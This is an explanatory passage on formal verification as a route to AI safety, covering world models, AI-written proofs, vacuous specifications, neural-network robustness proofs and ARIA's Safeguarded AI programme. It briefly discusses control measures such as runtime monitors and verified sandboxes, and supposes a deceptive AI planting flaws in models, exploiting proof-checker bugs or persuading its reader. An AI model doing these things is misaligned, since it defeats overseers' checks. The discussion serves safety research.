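Dickson gave misinformation as another example. A genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where its answers will end up or whose minds to model. The problem arises even within software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a description of that server, including the bug.

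Proponents reply that much safety work can do without a definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. For DNA synthesis, Omohundro later suggested that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences and the machine could reject all others. The proof would then cover whether the machine follows the list, and the board would remain responsible for judging what is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian in an image.

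Ammann accepted that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. It suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that science understands well. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann answered that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. These are good reasons to pursue the work, but they fall well short of what the 2023 paper promised to owners who want to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

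### Models of an open world

Dickson's central objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but the verification did not cover the physical landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is far harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting point, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concluded that proofs would at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likened the proposals about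 biology to asking for a thousand years of progress.

Dickson thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the 2024 framework requires only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper, but the 2023 paper does describe making violations physically impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly reply that a world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. They would describe people nondeterministically, which means that the model lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. Such a model doesn't require simulating anybody's brain, but the system has to be more cautious. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the model allows a pedestrian to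 step out 8 metres ahead at any moment, and the car cannot swerve, no policy at that speed is provably safe. The car must slow down, or the engineers must justify a model that rules this out.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. The test would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a body, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it in. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a safety check. But Ammann admits that a full defence of this kind is beyond present abilities. The test would also miss harmful sequences inserted directly into human cells by gene editing, a danger Dickson had also mentioned.

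Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the course of one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can inspect. Their other general reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over testing, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate.

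They also plan for the possibility that the model fails. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety from where it would be a couple of steps ahead. If not, the backup takes over at the next step. The verifier therefore never has to prove that the advanced AI is safe in the long run.

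Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is strong against an unconditional guarantee, but engineers have good reason to monitor the world model if the guarantee holds only while that model is accurate. They would still need a reliable model for the backup, and sensors that reveal errors in the world model before it is too late to act.

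### Whether the proofs would come in time

In 2023 fully automatic verification of large programs did not exist. Tegmark and Omohundro expected it soon because AI systems had proved 56.5% of a collection of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications, on which experts had already spent decades. If only an AI beyond human level could produce them, they would come too late to prevent the dangers they were meant to address.

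Ammann replied that AI already helped programmers and could similarly help people write formal models. An assistant could draft parts of a model, or look for surprising consequences that expose a gap in a specification. Ammann added that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Those scores are now old, and they measured only the ability to prove statements that somebody had already formalised.

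Hatfield-Dodds thought verified software was worth having but could not replace work on AI safety, and that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. Omohundro replied that a powerful AI could accept only formal problem statements, return solutions with proofs, and still solve any problem people want solved. But someone would have to state each problem formally, and nobody knows how to do that for many of the things people ask of AI.

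Ammann does not want AI to take over the modelling entirely, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could build flaws into the model. Ideally, human experts would be able to audit the whole model. Faster proof-writing would not shorten the audit, and an AI that drafted models faster would give the experts more to read.

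## 2025–2026: AI-written proofs and proofs about neural networks

The forecast that AI would soon write proofs about large amounts of software came true within about three years. By October 2026 an AI model had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs concern ordinary code. Researchers have proved much less about learned systems such as neural networks, which are the main target of the 2023 and 2024 proposals.

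### Vericoding

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark (2025), define "vericoding" as having a language model write a program that provably meets a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which the model works from a description in ordinary language and the program is not proved correct. They tested off-the-shelf models on 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs).

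| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets contain different numbers of problems, so the table is not a clean comparison of languages. Part of the gap probably comes from how much of the proving each tool does. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that because Dafny has a solver, the model often doesn't need to write a long proof script. The model still has to supply the invariants.

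These scores are already out of date. Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate on pure verification in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Vericoding starts from a specification that somebody has already written. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) also studied whether an agent can write the specification. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write specifications for problems in the Lean benchmark Clever, and judged them "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. It is hard to be more certain than that, because the step from intention to specification is still informal.

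### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) moved from benchmark problems to software in everyday use. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic's researchers had Claude prove security properties of libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on vast numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The inputs reach a library through entry points, which are small test programs that each pass the input to some part of the library.

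The study turned such tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which as a Hoare triple looks roughly like this:

```
{the input is any string of bytes under 64 MB}
compiled program for one entry point
{normal exit: no crash, no memory-safety error, no failed assertion}
```

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that a program is allowed to use, and attackers often exploit such errors. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs under 64 MB, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years in libraries that a fuzzing project already covered.

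Accounts of the proofs' length differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Even the smaller figure is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years. This suggests that the labour of writing proofs, which kept verification rare for decades, is no longer the limiting factor, although length is a poor measure of difficulty and machine-written proofs may be repetitive.

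The 123 libraries are verified only in a narrow sense. The triple rules out crashes but does not require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every file into a black rectangle would satisfy it as long as it never crashed. The theorems also do not cover code that none of the 239 entry points reaches.

The proofs also depend on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, as the seL4 team still had to in 2009. But each proof applies to only one compiled program. Compiling the same library for x86, the processor family used in most servers and desktop computers, produces a different program, which the RISC-V proof does not cover.

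*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced it using frontier AI models guided by human experts. They chose x86, although it is notably harder to model than RISC-V, because many more real systems use it.

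### Verified programs that promise nothing

In the library study the property was much the same for every entry point, and it came from existing tests. Things can go wrong in another way when an AI writes both the program and its specification. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a model produces this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
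{ result := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts it because the assignment axiom reduces the postcondition to 0 ≥ 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, the method returns 0. This is a vacuous proof, meaning that the proof is valid but the statement it proves is too weak to show whether the method behaves as intended.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how far a verifier's approval can diverge from correctness. They distinguish whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the separately written specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for. Many evaluations report only the first.

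One experiment used a rebuilt version of a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, solves a programming problem in Dafny, the Dafny verifier checks the solution, and a compiler translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at every problem in three collections. The last two columns give shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| Collection | Attempts | Dafny accepts | Has any postcondition | Postcondition refers to the specification |
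|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues stress the figure in the last column, which is roughly one-fortieth of the acceptance rate. They acknowledge that it measures form. A program passes if its postcondition mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. The Dafny division program would fail because it writes its postcondition inline, while a program whose postcondition cites a predicate defined as "true" would pass.

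The column before it is better evidence. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some properties of these programs, such as that they terminate, but nothing about their answers, because a missing postcondition is equivalent to the postcondition "true".

The likely cause is the prompt, in which Li and colleagues gave the model an example method without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 reproduced this pattern, so the experiment is not evidence that it cannot write postconditions. Of its HumanEval attempts, 92.6% passed the standard tests but only 77.4% passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted gave a wrong answer or otherwise failed.

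The other experiment used the team's own system, in which one AI agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and every component must have a postcondition that refers to the specification. This closes the gap in the table, but the specification itself may still be wrong. On a collection of Rust problems, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts ended in a fully verified program, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder collection, drawn from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 verified programs failed (14.8%). A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible, and these causes can't be told apart from the totals alone.

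A more direct check turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (41%) also passed this check and a comparison of their preconditions with the intended ones. In most cases, then, the program was apparently right but its specification was not. The 41% is much lower than the 98.8% on Clever, but the two studies used different problems, languages and standards of validity, so the true rate of valid AI-written specifications could be closer to either figure.

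### What remains for people to check

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model of the software and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company with an interest in that conclusion, but their example is fair. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to restate part of Anthropic's agent software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. The bugs were real, and finding them was useful. But, as Barwise argued about models, a theorem about the Lean version applies to the running software only if the two behave alike.

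Keles argues that a proof is harder for a reader to check than a bug report. Anyone who doubts a bug report can run the program on the input that triggers the bug, but a proof makes a claim about all inputs, so a reader who wants to rely on it has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover. Readers used to skip this work because they assumed that nobody would spend years verifying something trivial, and that reviewers would have noticed if someone had. Now that a model can produce proofs in bulk, the existence of a proof is no longer a sign that someone thought the theorem was worth years of effort. Keles wants people to name the properties proved and the parts trusted instead of speaking of "formally verified software", and gives Anthropic's study as an example of good practice.

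When proofs are easy to produce, more depends on the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro's assurance that even a hostile AI cannot prove a false theorem holds only if the checker has no errors. According to Keles, people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model might have exploited a flaw in Lean's core, and a separate validation tool, comparator, is becoming standard. This weakens the argument only a little, because a small checker is still far easier to defend than a large program.

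### Robustness as a Hoare triple

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to replace neural networks with verified code after training. Developers have kept deploying the networks, so proofs about the networks themselves matter.

The simplest kind of neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this for a set number of layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the program needs no loops, so it always finishes and the prover needs no invariant. In these respects it is an easy program, but it lacks a specification, since nobody can write down, for example, which arrangements of pixels show a cat.

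Researchers therefore often prove robustness, which needs no definition of a cat. Take an image a to which the network gives the label "cat", and a small number ε. The claim is

```
{every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of a}
y := the network's label for x
{y = "cat"}
```

A proof rules out the well-known trick of making the network mislabel an image by changing it slightly, often too slightly for people to notice. It covers only the neighbourhood of one image. If the network mislabels that image, for example a picture of a dog, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every picture in that neighbourhood.

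The difficulty in proving such triples comes from the simple function between the layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Consider a tiny network with one input and two such units:

```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)      for x from 0 to 2
```

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take.

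| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

So y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the left-hand unit and 2 in the right-hand unit at the same time.

The remedy is to split the problem where a unit switches on. If x is at most 1, the right-hand unit gives 0 and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and this proves the triple

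```
{0 ≤ x ≤ 2} y := ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) {0 ≤ y ≤ 1}
```

which interval arithmetic alone could not. The algebra matters as much as the split. With intervals only, the case from 1 to 2 would still give a range of 0 to 2.

Each unit can be on or off, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Many never occur (here the left-hand unit is never off in a way that matters, which leaves two cases out of four), but a large network still has far too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. They used it on networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Splitting every unit would have produced up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would also give fast methods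 for many other hard problems, such as scheduling.

Practical verifiers have to combine the two approaches. Loose bounds are quick to compute, and if they imply the postcondition, the proof is finished. If they don't, the property may or may not hold, and the verifier has to split further or stop without an answer.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Robustness is a property of a small region of inputs. Proving how well a network does its whole task requires a way to avoid checking every input individually. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights the procedure it has learned.

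Their networks were small transformers, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer containing only the component called attention. The task was to find the largest of K numbers. For ordinary code this is a beginner's exercise in Hoare's method, with the invariant "m is the largest number so far". A trained network may get some lists wrong, and then the triple that guarantees the right answer for every list is false. Gross and colleagues therefore proved lower bounds on accuracy, the share of inputs the network gets right.

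Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy. This is easy for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, since there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, but infeasible for 100-word texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰. A compact proof replaces most of this work with an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as building a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound should be close to the true accuracy, and computing it should take much less work than trying every input. A poor explanation gives a low bound, and a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is another vacuous proof.

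The experiments gave preliminary evidence that better understanding does make proofs shorter. They also revealed a problem that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left over, as interval arithmetic does on a smaller scale. Suppose that 100 leftover terms can each shift the result by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they will typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will still fail.

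Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case might help. This may well be the only way to handle large networks, but it loses the worst-case guarantee that made proof attractive against a capable adversary, who looks for untypical cases. They also left out components that ordinary language models contain, and they report gaining no qualitatively new insight into the network from the proofs. Their task, finding the largest number, has an exact specification, whereas for a chatbot the prover would first have to specify harm, which is difficult.

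### ARIA's change of course

The largest publicly funded programme on guaranteed safe AI has shifted in line with the evidence. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its *Safeguarded AI* programme, led by David Dalrymple, to develop quantitative safety guarantees, which it thought other research had neglected. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim, in early 2024, was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical domains.

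Technical Area 2 of the plan was to develop the machine learning that the approach needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) records a call in June 2025 for a single team to lead its next phase, with a budget of £18 million. ARIA cancelled the phase shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's leadership said it would more likely than not have chosen nobody. Successive frontier models had improved so fast at software research that many of the capabilities the team was to build now seemed likely to arrive anyway. The money and attention went instead to Technical Area 1, the shared tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

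Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and ARIA says the programme is shifting toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents.

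Proofs about ordinary code might help contain learned systems. If an agent can reach the outside world only through a verified program, the proof guarantees limits on which files the agent can open and which machines it can contact, without anyone having to understand its neural network. The proof does not cover harm the agent could do through channels the specification leaves open, such as a persuasive message to the person who reads its output.
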